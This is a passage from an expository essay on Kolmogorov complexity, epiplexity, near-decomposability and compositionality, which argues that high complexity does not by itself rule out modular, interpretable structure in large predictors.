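where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that X produces. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. The two parts of this code have names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with T steps can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. The definition uses a source rather than a single string because adding a time limit to sophistication would leave every string with almost none. An interpreter that runs any program and stops after a fixed time could serve as the model for every string, with the string's shortest fast program as the leftover.

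Pseudorandom generators, such as the cipher with a secret 256-bit key described earlier, show what the time limit changes. A billion bits of output have a complexity of a few thousand bits at most, yet no efficient program can tell them from coin flips. Limiting the running time in the definition of K doesn't help, because the generator is fast. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, an n-bit output has

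H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε, which is negligible for a good generator, is the largest advantage that an efficient test can have in telling the output from coin flips. Time-bounded entropy is thus nearly as high as it can be, and epiplexity is almost zero. The reason is that a model that predicted the output better than chance would itself be a test that exposes the generator. The model that gives every string the same probability therefore can't be beaten by much, and its program is very short. Fortnow proves a companion result about learning. If an efficient model fits the generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does, and gives no string an extremely small probability, then the model must itself be almost uniform.

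Much less is known about how large epiplexity can get. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to log n. For a trillion bits, log2 n is only about 40. The proof doesn't give an example of such a source, and the evidence that real data have high epiplexity comes from experiments.

### Measurements from training curves

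Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. In the simpler of their two methods, they train a network on fresh data and record its loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data before it trains on it. The estimate of epiplexity is

S ≈ sum over all training steps of (loss at that step − final loss).

On a graph, this is the area between the training curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The area is zero for coin flips, because the loss never falls, and small for a repeated pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is larger for text, because the loss keeps falling for a long time as the network learns increasingly rare regularities. Since the weights stay fixed when the trained network encodes the dataset, recurring facts such as the founding years count as structure, as they should for a predictor.

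This simpler method has no rigorous guarantee. In the more rigorous method, a student network learns from samples that a teacher network generates, and the researchers add up how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's at each step. This produces an actual code for the student but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, though the two sets of estimates correlate well. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and can be used to directly train networks to extract structure.

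Finzi and colleagues first tested epiplexity on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. An eight-bit rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained a network to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the network soon predicted perfectly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, it made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The three programs that generate the data have practically the same length.

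For rule 54, the researchers also allowed some networks to write out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, networks that predicted the final row directly did better, and epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think these networks learned to recognise moving patterns and the results of their collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did better and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself. An observer with less computing power can therefore need a longer model of the same data.

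The researchers then compared web text, chess games and small images, using 5 billion tokens of each (a token is a character for text and chess, and a pixel for images). In all of them, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, and over 99 per cent of their information was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

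For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combine the simpler method with published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. With unlimited computing power, a dataset of N tokens has an estimated epiplexity of

S = β/(1 − β) × D0^β × N^(1−β),

where β and D0 are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. Their constants give the following values for a trillion tokens, converted to bits:

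| Data | Structure (billion bits) | Leftover (trillion bits) | Share of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2.7 | 3.3% |
| Images, as codes for patches | 14 | 4.8–6.1 | 0.2–0.3% |
| Video, as codes for patches | 7.5 | 1.7 | 0.45% |
| Images, as raw pixels | 1.3–5.0 | 3.3–4.5 | 0.03–0.15% |

The absolute values are rough, since the simpler method tends to overestimate and the tokens differ between kinds of data. But text also had the highest value in the smaller experiments, which used the more rigorous method. Even if the true value for text were ten times lower, it would still be 9 billion bits. So a good model of text is large even when the noise is left out. The measure indicates how much structure there is to understand, but not whether that structure comes in parts that people could study separately.

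### Short descriptions of opaque things

An object with low Kolmogorov complexity can still be hard to interpret. *An Analogy for Interpretability* gives an example from chess, a table that lists a best move for every possible position. A short program could produce it by working backwards from finished games and choosing the alphabetically first move when several are equally good. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, as Finzi and colleagues note, so the table has a very low K. But it has more than 10^40 rows, and each row shows a move without the reason for it. The reason lies in the tree of possible continuations, which already has 8,902 branches after three moves.

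If the program breaks ties at random and one position in ten has two equally good moves, the random choices add at least 10^39 bits to the table's complexity. The table's moves are just as good as before, and the table is no easier or harder for people to understand.

The program that computes the table is legible in one respect, since a reader knows exactly how it chooses every move. But nobody could predict its move in a difficult position without carrying out the search, which illustrates the post's point that someone can know a rule perfectly and still be surprised by an example.

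AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a similar real case. It learned chess by playing against itself, so its short training program needs no human games as data. If the random numbers used in training came from a pseudorandom generator with a short seed, the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity. The short program still does not make the tens of millions of parameters readable.

The output of a pseudorandom generator is opaque for another reason. It has a short explanation, but nobody can feasibly find it from the output alone.

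Understanding every step of a process is not enough to understand where it leads. The Collatz rule, for example, takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 after 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18, but from 27 it takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. A child can carry out each step, but for more than eighty years mathematicians tried without success to prove that every starting number leads to 1.

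High complexity doesn't make an object opaque. The table of founding years has a complexity of ten million bits, but anyone can look up a town, correct its year and know that no other answer will change. If each year were 1000 plus the last three digits of the town's number, the complexity would drop to a few hundred bits, but the table would be hardly any easier to use. Like the encyclopedia, the original table is an exception to premise 3, and it is also a small predictor, since it answers questions about towns. But it is an easy case because its entries do not interact, and some functions cannot be split into parts that don't interact.

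| | Legible | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Low K** | A table of a million towns whose founding years follow a simple rule | A table of perfect chess moves that breaks ties alphabetically |
| **High K** | The same table of towns with arbitrary years | The same chess table with ties broken at random |

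## What it means for something to be modular

The table of founding years is modular because no row depends on any other, so a reader can take the rows one at a time. Programmers also call a program modular when its larger functions are built from smaller ones, so that a reader who has learned the small functions can quickly follow the large ones. An object that is modular in the first sense is separable, meaning that someone can describe each part without the others, while one that is modular in the second sense is composed, meaning that parts recur inside larger parts. A list of unrelated facts is separable but not composed.

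### The chain rule

Describing two things together costs less than describing them apart if they have something in common. The chain rule states what the pair costs:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), approximately.

A program can print x and then use x to print y, so the shortest program for the pair is at most as long as the shortest program for x plus the shortest program that prints y given x. The harder half of the proof shows that no program for the pair can be shorter than this by more than an amount on the order of the logarithm of the lengths involved. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives a version that is accurate to within a constant, in which the program for y receives the shortest program for x instead of x itself. That shortest program provides both x and K(x), which no general method can compute from x alone.

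The rule also depends on how programs end. When one program follows another, the computer must be able to detect where the first one stops. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains that ordinary programs need extra bits to mark this boundary, but self-delimiting programs don't, because their own code shows where they end.

The saving from describing two things together is their algorithmic mutual information:

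I(x;y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

Suppose x is a record of a million coin flips, and y is the first half of x followed by half a million new flips. Each has a complexity of about a million bits, but the pair has only 1.5 million, so they share 500,000 bits. By the chain rule, knowing either string shortens the description of the other by the same 500,000 bits.

Claude Shannon's older theory of information also defines mutual information, but for random sources whose probabilities are known, while Kolmogorov's version needs only the two texts being compared. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Kolmogorov's doubt that anyone could clearly apply Shannon's theory to the information in a novel, or in its translation relative to the original.

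For many parts, the chain rule gives

K(x1, x2, ..., xn) = K(x1) + K(x2|x1) + K(x3|x1,x2) + ...

If the parts are independent, the earlier ones don't help describe the later ones, so the complexities of all the parts add up. An object of any complexity can therefore consist of small, separate parts if there are enough of them.

Independence has to hold for the whole collection, not just for each pair. Let x and y be separate records of a million coin flips, and let z have a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Any two of the three share no information, yet the three together have a complexity of two million bits, not three million, because any two determine the third.

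Most real collections lie between independence and complete overlap. For example, a cookbook might have 10,000 recipes, each 2,000 bits long, of which 500 bits describe a sauce. There are 1,000 different sauces, and each occurs in ten recipes. Written out separately, the recipes take 20 million bits. If each sauce is written only once, the sauces take 500,000 bits and the rest of the recipes take 15 million. Recording which sauce goes with which recipe takes about 10 bits per recipe, or 100,000 in all. The total is 15.6 million bits, a saving of 22 per cent. Two recipes share about 500 bits if they have the same sauce, and almost none otherwise.

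In either edition, a cook who wants to make one dish reads about 2,000 bits. How much a person has to take in at once depends on the size of a recipe and the number of references in it, so it would stay the same if the book were a thousand times longer. The example is convenient in that a sauce recipe can be printed separately. *Information Distance* (2010) notes that two objects can have large mutual information but very little common information that anyone could extract this way.

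### Near-decomposability

Mutual information compares descriptions, so it can miss how parts affect each other. A lamp's design has little in common with a power station's, but the lamp goes out when the station fails. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the standard account of separateness in terms of interactions. Simon studied organisations, economies and human problem solving, and looked for properties that all these kinds of complex systems share.

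His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is nearly uniform within each room, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days it is nearly uniform throughout the building.

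Simon puts the rates of heat flow into a square table, or matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j for each degree of difference between them. If cubicles in the same room stand next to each other in the table, all the large entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon calls a system with such a matrix nearly decomposable. It has two properties:

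- In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each part depends on the others only through aggregates, such as the average temperature of a room.

The two time scales can be far apart, as in a building with two rooms of two cubicles each. Suppose a one-degree difference across a partition changes the temperature on each side by one degree per hour, and the wall between the rooms conducts heat a hundredth as well. A temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room then halves about every 21 minutes, while a difference between the two rooms takes about 35 hours to halve.

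Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature of the whole building. The system also takes fewer numbers to describe. A building of 100 rooms with ten cubicles each has 499,500 pairs of cubicles, and in an arbitrary system each pair might need its own coefficient. If the building is nearly decomposable, it needs 4,500 coefficients for the pairs of cubicles within rooms and at most 4,950 for the pairs of rooms, which together are under 2 per cent of the original number.

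Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, because it depends on how small ε has to be. Simon remarks that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have the property, but he argues, partly through a parable about two watchmakers, that nature produces many systems that do.

Heat flow is an easy case because a weak link has a weak effect. In a computer program, a single bit passed from one part to another can completely change what the second part does. The parts may still be modules if someone who knows only what that bit means can predict the second part's behaviour. Modularity in programs therefore depends on how little a person has to know about one part to understand another, and the amount of data passed between them is only a rough guide to this.

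### Why separability is not enough

A random string is as separable as anything can be. If someone cuts a record of a million coin flips into a thousand pieces, the complexities of the pieces add up to that of the whole, and no piece helps to describe any other. A reader can study any piece without the rest, but it has no pattern to learn. Simon says that people can exhibit a structure without redundancy but cannot describe it more simply.

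The founding years are just as random. People can use the table because each short entry answers a question someone might ask, and it does so because of what it refers to. Separability does not guarantee that the parts make sense, or that learning one makes the next easier to learn.

When a part is reused, understanding one copy makes the next easier to understand. Simon illustrates this with an eight-by-eight square of 64 letters. The top left corner has A and B above C and D, and this small block, which he calls a, occurs four times in the square. So do three other blocks, m, r and h. Two copies each of a and m, placed diagonally, form a larger block w. Blocks r and h form x in the same way, and w and x form the whole square. Writing down these definitions takes 35 symbols instead of 64. The definitions also provide an order for learning the square, from the letters to the small blocks,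 then the large blocks, then the whole.

Simon observes that hierarchies usually consist of only a few kinds of component arranged in many ways, just as all proteins are made of about twenty amino acids. He does not propose a measure of this property.

### Complexity compared with complexity given the symbols

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, proposed such a number for representations. A representation here is a large table of numbers, Z, such as the activity of one layer of a neural network in response to each of many images. They assume that the shortest program for Z has a particular form. It contains a short sequence of symbols for each row of Z, which they call a sentence, and a function f that turns sentences into rows. A last part of the program corrects whatever f gets wrong. The sentences belong to a private code,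 whichever makes the program shortest, and are not in English. If W is the complete list of sentences, the measure is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The denominator is the length of f plus the length of the corrections. The score is high if Z is complex on its own but simple given the sentences.

For example, suppose the code has ten words and every sentence is six words long, so there are a million possible sentences. Z has ten million rows of 600 bits each, and each row corresponds to a sentence chosen at random. Writing down the sentences for all ten million rows takes about 199 million bits.

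If each word stands for a fixed string of 100 bits and f joins six of these strings end to end, f needs only the ten strings and a little code, perhaps 2,000 bits in total. The score is about 100,000. If each sentence instead stands for an arbitrary string of 600 bits, like an idiom whose meaning has nothing to do with its words, f has to be a table with a million entries. The table takes 600 million bits, so the score is 799/600, or about 1.3. The arbitrary representation is four times as complex as the word-by-word one but has a far lower score.

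A representation with low complexity also scores low. One that is the same for every image, for example, has a tiny K(Z) because a very short program can produce it. A high score therefore requires complexity that comes from the variety of the sentences and not from f. Elmoznino and colleagues add that a modular f is short for the same reason as well-organised software, because each module is defined only once, however often the function uses it.

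The researchers tested the measure on artificial representations whose generating programs they knew. The score rose with sentence length and fell when meanings belonged to groups of words rather than single words. They also studied pairs of artificial agents that had learned to communicate about objects with several attributes, such as colour and shape. Ordinary training produced a language with a score of 1, the lowest possible, which means the messages were arbitrary labels. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the agents and first trained them on their predecessors' messages. The sentences were given in these tests, but someone would have to find them for the representations inside a real network, and the 2024 work only sketches a method for that.

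Something can also be easy to read and still score low on this measure. If the sentences are town names and the rows are their founding years, f is an arbitrary table and scores low, although anyone can read it. A predictor that holds a billion unrelated facts would score low for the same reason, however neatly it stored them.

### What the whole adds to its parts

Two years later, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, published a definition that applies to any object once someone has chosen how to divide it. Let x consist of two parts, a and b. Each of the three has a best model, the model part of its shortest two-part code. The amount of new compositional structure in x is

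K(model of x | model of a, model of b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole for someone who already has the models of the parts.

In the main example, the object is a long computer program, and its model is the library of reusable functions that makes the complete program shortest. Suppose an 800-bit block occurs once in each of two fragments, and calling a function takes 50 bits. For either fragment alone, turning the block into a function would take 850 bits instead of 800, so neither fragment's library contains it. For the two fragments together, one definition and two calls take 900 bits instead of 1,600. The joint library therefore contains a function, about 800 bits long, that neither separate library has.

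If the block occurs twice in each fragment, both libraries already contain the function. Joining the fragments still saves 800 bits, because one definition is enough for both, but the joint library contains nothing new. If the fragments are unrelated programs, the best joint library is the two old libraries combined.

| Two fragments that contain | Shared information | New compositional structure |
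|---|---|---|
| The same block, once each | 700 bits | 800 bits |
| The same block, twice each | 800 bits | 0 |
| Nothing in common | 0 | 0 |

Unrelated programs score zero however long they are, so the definition excludes objects that are merely separable. A random string also scores zero, because its parts and the whole all have the same trivial model. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, apart from exact ties and small overheads, new compositional structure always comes with mutual information. Mutual information can occur without new compositional structure, as the middle row of the table shows.

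The joint library can also reorganise old functions. One fragment may need a routine for multiplying matrices and the other a routine for computing the length of a vector. In the shortest joint library, the second routine may call the first, which adds a new connection between two existing routines.

Applying the definition at every level of a division shows at which levels new structure appears. In a collection of photographs, a single picture of a cat contains enough edges and textures to make them worth including in the model, but the concept of a cat becomes worth including only after many pictures, and particular breeds need still more.

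The ideal definition relies on the best model of an object, so, like sophistication, it can treat a table of arbitrary facts as noise. Practical versions avoid this problem by allowing only certain kinds of model.

### Strings evolved for structure and for composition

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition by evolving one group of strings to maximize compositional structure and another to maximize structural information, then comparing the results. Each string had 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight.

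Each model was a grammar, which here means a list of abbreviations. If A stands for 01 and B stands for AA, then B expands to 0101. The grammar is the first part of the two-part code, and the second part is the string rewritten with the abbreviations. A fitting program searched for repeated patterns and added an abbreviation only if doing so shortened the whole code.

To score a string for composition, the researchers cut it in half repeatedly until the pieces were four symbols long. This gave 63 pieces, including the complete string, and 31 joins between pieces, at five scales. They fitted a grammar to every piece and calculated how much of the combined grammar was new at each join. A rule copied from either half added nothing to the total, a modified rule added the size of its changes, and an entirely new rule added its full length. Since the names of rules are arbitrary, the program first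 matched up rules that played the same role. The researchers divided each join's total by the length of the joined piece and took the average at each scale. They then combined the five averages, giving extra weight to the weakest scales so that a string with all its structure at one scale could not score well.

The other group's score was the length of the grammar for the complete string, which estimates structural information regardless of how the structure is organised.

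Each run started from 10,000 random strings. In every generation, the program produced 5,000 new strings by mixing pairs of old ones and changing about two symbols in each, then kept the best 10,000 of the old and new strings combined. A run lasted 2,000 generations, and the researchers did ten runs for each score with different random numbers. Both scores rose and then levelled off.

They then analysed the strings with a different algorithm, which builds a grammar by making a rule for every pattern that repeats. The strings evolved for composition had much deeper grammars, with several levels of rules nested inside other rules. Yet these grammars had fewer rules, shorter rules and fewer symbols in total. Plots of where each string matched itself showed that the strings evolved for composition had many repeated patterns with smaller repeated patterns inside them. The strings evolved for structural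 information looked more like random strings with a few long repeats.

Some of this follows from the design, since a score that rewards long grammars produces long grammars, and one that requires new rules at five scales encourages nesting. But the structural score did not discourage nesting, and the extra structure in its strings still took the form of long, flat rules. So one object can have more structure than another but less hierarchy. Finzi and colleagues estimated that text has billions of bits of structure, but that estimate does not show whether the structure is nested or flat.

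The strings are tiny, at most 384 bits, and the researchers have not established how stable the scores would be with other compression methods. They found a similar pattern in 64-by-64-pixel images, with three runs for each score. The small networks that generated the images were about the same size in both groups, but those evolved for composition reused their internal features more. Their images had unified motifs, while many of the others were stacks of unrelated coloured bands. The experiments did not test whether people find composed objects easier to understand.

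The two measures by Elmoznino's group also treat depth differently. In the 2024 tests, adding levels with their own rules to a grammar lowered the score because it made f longer. Under the 2026 definition, new rules at a higher level are what raise the score. A system could therefore count as compositional on one measure but not on the other.

### Where to make the cuts

Both the score and the profile depend on how you divide the object. Cutting Simon's square into blocks two letters wide makes the repetition obvious, but cutting it into strips three letters wide hides most of it. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with methods that estimate the complexity of a network's weights block by block. The tables available for these methods cover blocks of at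 most four by four bits. If the meaningful patterns are larger, it is hard to tell a truly complex object from one whose structure the division has hidden.

Elmoznino and colleagues leave the choice of division as an open problem. They conjecture that an object's natural division is the one whose joins add the most new structure in total, because it brings together pieces that have something new in common. They prove that the best division of the whole by this measure also divides each piece in the best way. They have not shown that it matches the divisions people find natural, or that it recovers the history of an object that grew by combination.

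Nobody could find it by checking every possibility, either. A string of 128 symbols has about 10^73 possible divisions into nested pairs, even if every part must be an unbroken stretch. The parts of a trained network can be scattered across its list of weights, which makes the search even harder.

### Wikipedia, measured

The respondent's example of something complex and usable was Wikipedia. The English edition of 3 March 2006 was 4.8 billion bytes, including markup (Mahoney, 2006, *About the Test Data*). It had just passed a million articles, so the average article was just under 5,000 bytes, which takes a few minutes to read.

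The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they make the first billion bytes of this text. The leading program, nncp, reduces them to 106.6 million bytes, or 107.3 million including the decompressor. The Kolmogorov complexity of this portion is therefore at most about 860 million bits. If the rest compresses equally well, the upper bound for the full edition is about 4.1 billion bits, or about 4,000 bits per article.

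The chain rule gives a rough idea of how separable the text is. nncp compresses the first tenth of the billion bytes to 14.9 million bytes, and the other nine tenths add 91.7 million, or 10.2 million each on average. If each tenth would compress to 14.9 million bytes on its own, about a third of the information in a later tenth is already present in the earlier text. The true share could be quite different, because both compressed sizes are only upper limits and the later text may be easier to compress even on its own.

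A tenth contains roughly 20,000 articles. A single article shares a much larger part of its information with the rest than a tenth does, because a compressor that starts from nothing has to learn English spelling and grammar from that article alone. A human reader already knows English, so the useful quantity for that reader is the complexity of an article given the language. By this standard, articles are much closer to independent, though not fully. *fx2-cmix*, which won a prize in October 2024 for compressing the same text, includes an updated article order among its improvements. Reordering articles helps a compressor only if some of them share more with each other than with the rest.

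The links between articles follow a similar pattern. A typical article links to dozens of others out of a million, mostly on related subjects, so a table of links between articles would be almost all zeros. Articles on large countries are an exception because a huge number of others link to them. Simon found the same problem in economies, where consumers have strong ties to most industries, and he loosened his definition slightly to allow for it. Wikipedia is nearly decomposable in this looser sense. An editor can usually correct one article without touching the others, and a reader follows a link only when a term is unfamiliar.

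Wikipedia is also composed, though nobody has measured to what extent. Editors write a template for the facts about a town once and use it in thousands of articles, and such a template would be pointless in an encyclopedia with only one town. The article on photosynthesis relies on the one on chlorophyll, which relies on the one on molecules. We can't tell how much of this structure there is from the compressed sizes, because they measure all shared information, including the grammar that every article repeats as well as any structure that appears only when articles are combined.

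All these properties depend on how Wikipedia's editors have arranged it. The compressed file contains the same information in a ninth of the space, but no one can look up an individual article in it. Reading the last article requires decompressing everything before it, which takes nearly three days.

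## When complexity does rule out modules

Some functions can't be divided into parts the way Wikipedia's editors divided their material into articles, no matter how the functions are rearranged. For these functions, premise 3 is close to true. The proof only requires counting how many bits a divided function would need.

### Splitting a function of twenty inputs

A function f with n binary inputs and a yes-or-no output can be fully specified by a table of 2^n rows with one bit in each, so its complexity is at most about 2^n bits. For example, the inputs might record which of 20 symptoms a patient has, and the output might be whether to admit the patient. The table for that function has 2^20, or 1,048,576, bits.

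In the simplest case, f contains a module if

f = g(h(some inputs), the other inputs),

where h passes on a single bit. For example, h could read five symptoms that concern the lungs and report whether the patient has pneumonia, and g could combine this report with the other fifteen symptoms. A reader can study h alone, and needs to know only what its one bit means in order to follow g.

Let a be the number of inputs that h reads. It has to lie between 2 and n − 1, because with one input h could only copy or reverse it, and with all n inputs g would have nothing left to do. The table of h takes 2^a bits. Since g reads n − a inputs plus the bit from h, its table takes 2^(n−a+1) bits. Another n bits are enough to mark which inputs go to h. So, up to a constant,

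K(f) ≤ 2^a + 2^(n−a+1) + n.

For n = 20, the two tables take the following space:

| Inputs read by h | Table of h (bits) | Table of g (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 524,288 | 524,292 |
| 5 | 32 | 65,536 | 65,568 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 64 | 32,832 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 4 | 524,292 |

The total is at most 524,292 bits, or 524,312 with the marks. A function whose complexity is clearly above half the maximum therefore has no split of this kind, whichever inputs h receives.

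Almost no functions have a split. Of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs, fewer than 2^524,312 have one. If someone fills in the table by flipping coins, the chance of getting a function that splits is below one in 2^524,000.

The function's table also shows why. Suppose it has one row for each setting of the inputs to h and one column for each setting of the other inputs. Because g receives only one bit about the row, a split exists exactly when the table has at most two different rows. Engineers call such a split an Ashenhurst-Curtis decomposition, and *A Relational Approach to Functional Decomposition of Logic Circuits* shows how to find one from a function's table. With ten inputs on each side, the table has 1,024 rows of 1,024 bits, and in a random table practically all the rows differ.

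An approximately correct split might still be useful. *Information Theory and the Complexity of Switching Networks* (1975) studies how much simpler a function's circuit can become if some entries in its table may change. The count above extends to approximate splits. If 1 per cent of the outputs may be wrong, a list of the errors takes about 0.081 × 2^n bits, by the formula for H(r) given earlier. For 20 inputs that is 84,700 bits, which raises the limit to about 609,000 bits, or 58 per cent of the maximum. No function with complexity above this limit has a split that gets 99 per cent of the outputs right. If the complexity is close to the maximum, every split gets at least about 11 per cent of the outputs wrong.

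### What the missing split does and does not exclude

The result depends on how many bits h may output. If it may output two, every function of 20 inputs has a split: h takes 19 inputs and outputs the answer for each value of the last one, and g selects between them. This split hardly helps a reader, because h contains the whole problem. Requiring ten inputs on each side is much more restrictive. Even if h outputs five bits, the tables for g and h take only 37,888 bits in total, so a function with near-maximum complexity still has no such split.

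A function without a one-bit split can still be easy to understand. A majority vote among 21 inputs is an example. Its complexity is very low, but it has no one-bit split because the rest of the calculation depends on how many of the first inputs were yes, and one bit can't convey that number.

The table of founding years is a harder case for the argument. A function could take a town's number, written as 20 binary digits, and return whether the town's founding year is odd. This function has nearly maximal complexity, so it has no split, but a reader can still look up any town. The count excludes intermediate results that summarise several inputs, such as "has pneumonia", but it allows separate rows, just as a random string has separable pieces. The rows are useful here because each one concerns a different town. An equally random table of symptoms would list a million combinations of the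 same 20 symptoms, and knowing the answer for one combination wouldn't help with another.

### Shannon's relays

Claude Shannon introduced this way of counting in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). Telephone exchanges used relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. Each relay could carry many contacts, and Shannon wanted to know how many contacts a circuit needs to compute any function of n inputs. For one to four inputs, the best known numbers were 1, 4, 8 and 14, and for a time it seemed that n^2 contacts might always be enough.

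Shannon showed that n^2 contacts are far too few for most Boolean functions of n inputs when n is large. There are fewer than (6m)^m networks with up to m contacts, and at most (2n)^m ways to assign the inputs to the contacts. Unless m is at least about 2^n/n, the product of these numbers is far smaller than 2^(2^n), the number of functions, so most functions need more than m contacts. For 20 inputs, 2^n/n is about 52,000, while n^2 is 400. The proof doesn't identify any particular function that needs so many contacts.

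The same estimate holds for circuits made of logic gates, as Beame and Sabharwal (2004) explain in their lecture notes. They also cite Oleg Lupanov's 1965 result that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for every function, so most functions need almost as many gates as the hardest ones.

Shannon also proved in this paper that the share of all functions that can be split into the form g(h(some inputs), the other inputs) approaches zero as n grows. He concluded that almost all functions are "of an extremely chaotic nature", without symmetries or other helpful relations.

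Real exchanges worked with far fewer contacts. If 20 relays share 52,000 contacts, each carries about 2,600, but almost all the relays that engineers used had fewer than 20 contacts. Shannon explained that the functions engineers need are far from a random selection. Designers can often choose codes that keep the circuits simple, and most tasks can be split into many small circuits. Shannon compared this to transcendental numbers, which, like pi, solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Almost all numbers are transcendental, but if you open a mathematics book at random, you are much more likely to find one that isn't.

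### Large complexity and nearly maximal complexity

A random function of 20 inputs has a complexity of about a million bits and can't be split into modules. A second function has 10,240 inputs, divided into 1,024 groups of ten. Each group has its own random table of 1,024 bits, which gives an output of 1 or 0 for each combination of its ten inputs. The whole function outputs 1 if an odd number of groups output 1, and 0 otherwise. This function also has a complexity of about a million bits, but it consists of 1,024 modules, and a person can study or correct any one table without looking at the others.

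The function without a split has the maximum complexity for its number of inputs, while the modular one is far below its maximum of 2^10,240 bits. Complexity close to the maximum for an object's size rules out modules of the kind defined above, but a large complexity in bits does not by itself. Much of the dispute about premise 3 comes from treating these two conditions as the same.

Large predictors are in the second situation. A model with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, slightly less than 2^44. A function of 1,000 input bits, about 125 characters of text, has a table with 2^1000 entries. The model's complexity is at most 2^−956 of that, so the counting argument has no bearing on whether the function splits. The argument already stops applying at 45 input bits, fewer than six characters, because half the maximum is then 2^44, which is more than the model's complexity.

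The argument can still apply to small parts of a model. About 16 million random tables with 20 inputs each fit in 2^44 bits. A predictor built from these tables would have many modules, but nobody could break any of them down further. An interpreter could only list each module's outputs for its possible inputs in a table.

Comparing the complexity of the weights with the size of their file can rule out some kinds of modules. Suppose one layer of a network connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, with 16 bits for each connection, or 16 million bits in total. If the neurons formed two equal groups with no connections between them, half the weights would be zero and the layer could be described in about 8 million bits. A layer whose weights are nearly incompressible is therefore not divided this way.

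That is a valid use of the count, but it applies to one implementation, and another implementation of the same function might divide neatly into modules. The file format also matters, because an incompressible file is evidence against modules only if its format has room for the interactions that modules would lack. The 1,024 tables of the modular function, written one after another, also form an incompressible file, because this format has no room for connections between the groups.

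### Small steps that mean nothing

A pessimist can accept all this and reply that it shows only that modules are possible. Every program that runs in a reasonable time consists of small steps, but those steps may mean nothing to a reader.

Tomaso Poggio, a learning theorist at MIT, and several co-authors have turned the observation about small steps into a theorem. In *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, Poggio and Fraser (2024) call a function compositionally sparse if it is composed of smaller functions that each depend on at most a fixed number of variables, and whose number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. For example, multiplying eight numbers takes only seven multiplications of two numbers each. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse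 by translating programs into circuits.

In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) explains where the small functions come from. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols in the cells of a long tape. If we draw a fresh copy of the tape for every step, each cell's contents after a step depend only on a few cells and the machine's internal state just before it, so a fixed number of gates with at most three inputs each can compute them. A run of T steps can reach only about T cells, so the copies contain roughly T^2 cells in total. If T grows no faster than some power of the number of inputs, neither does the number of gates.

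This proof breaks a computation into parts like "the symbol in cell 57 after step 1,203". The cipher with a secret key has such parts, and so does an obfuscated program. Poggio and Fraser also prove the converse for computable functions, that compositional sparsity implies computability in polynomial time. Compositional sparsity can't separate legible programs from opaque ones, because every program fast enough to be useful has it.

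The theorem does explain how deep networks can represent functions of many inputs. According to Poggio and Fraser, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of (1/ε)^d weights to approximate a smooth function of d inputs to within an error of ε. A deep network wired in the same pattern as the function needs only about (1/ε)^2 weights for each two-input part. For a function with eight inputs and seven such parts, and an error of 0.1, the deep network needs about 700 weights and the one-layer network about 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

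Practical predictors with many inputs stay far below the maximum complexity, since 2^n/n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. But compositional sparsity is only a meaningful restriction for a family of functions whose number of inputs keeps growing. Any single function with a fixed number of inputs satisfies the definition. Even a random function of 20 inputs is a composition of about 52,000 gates.

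### Which parts, and whether training finds them

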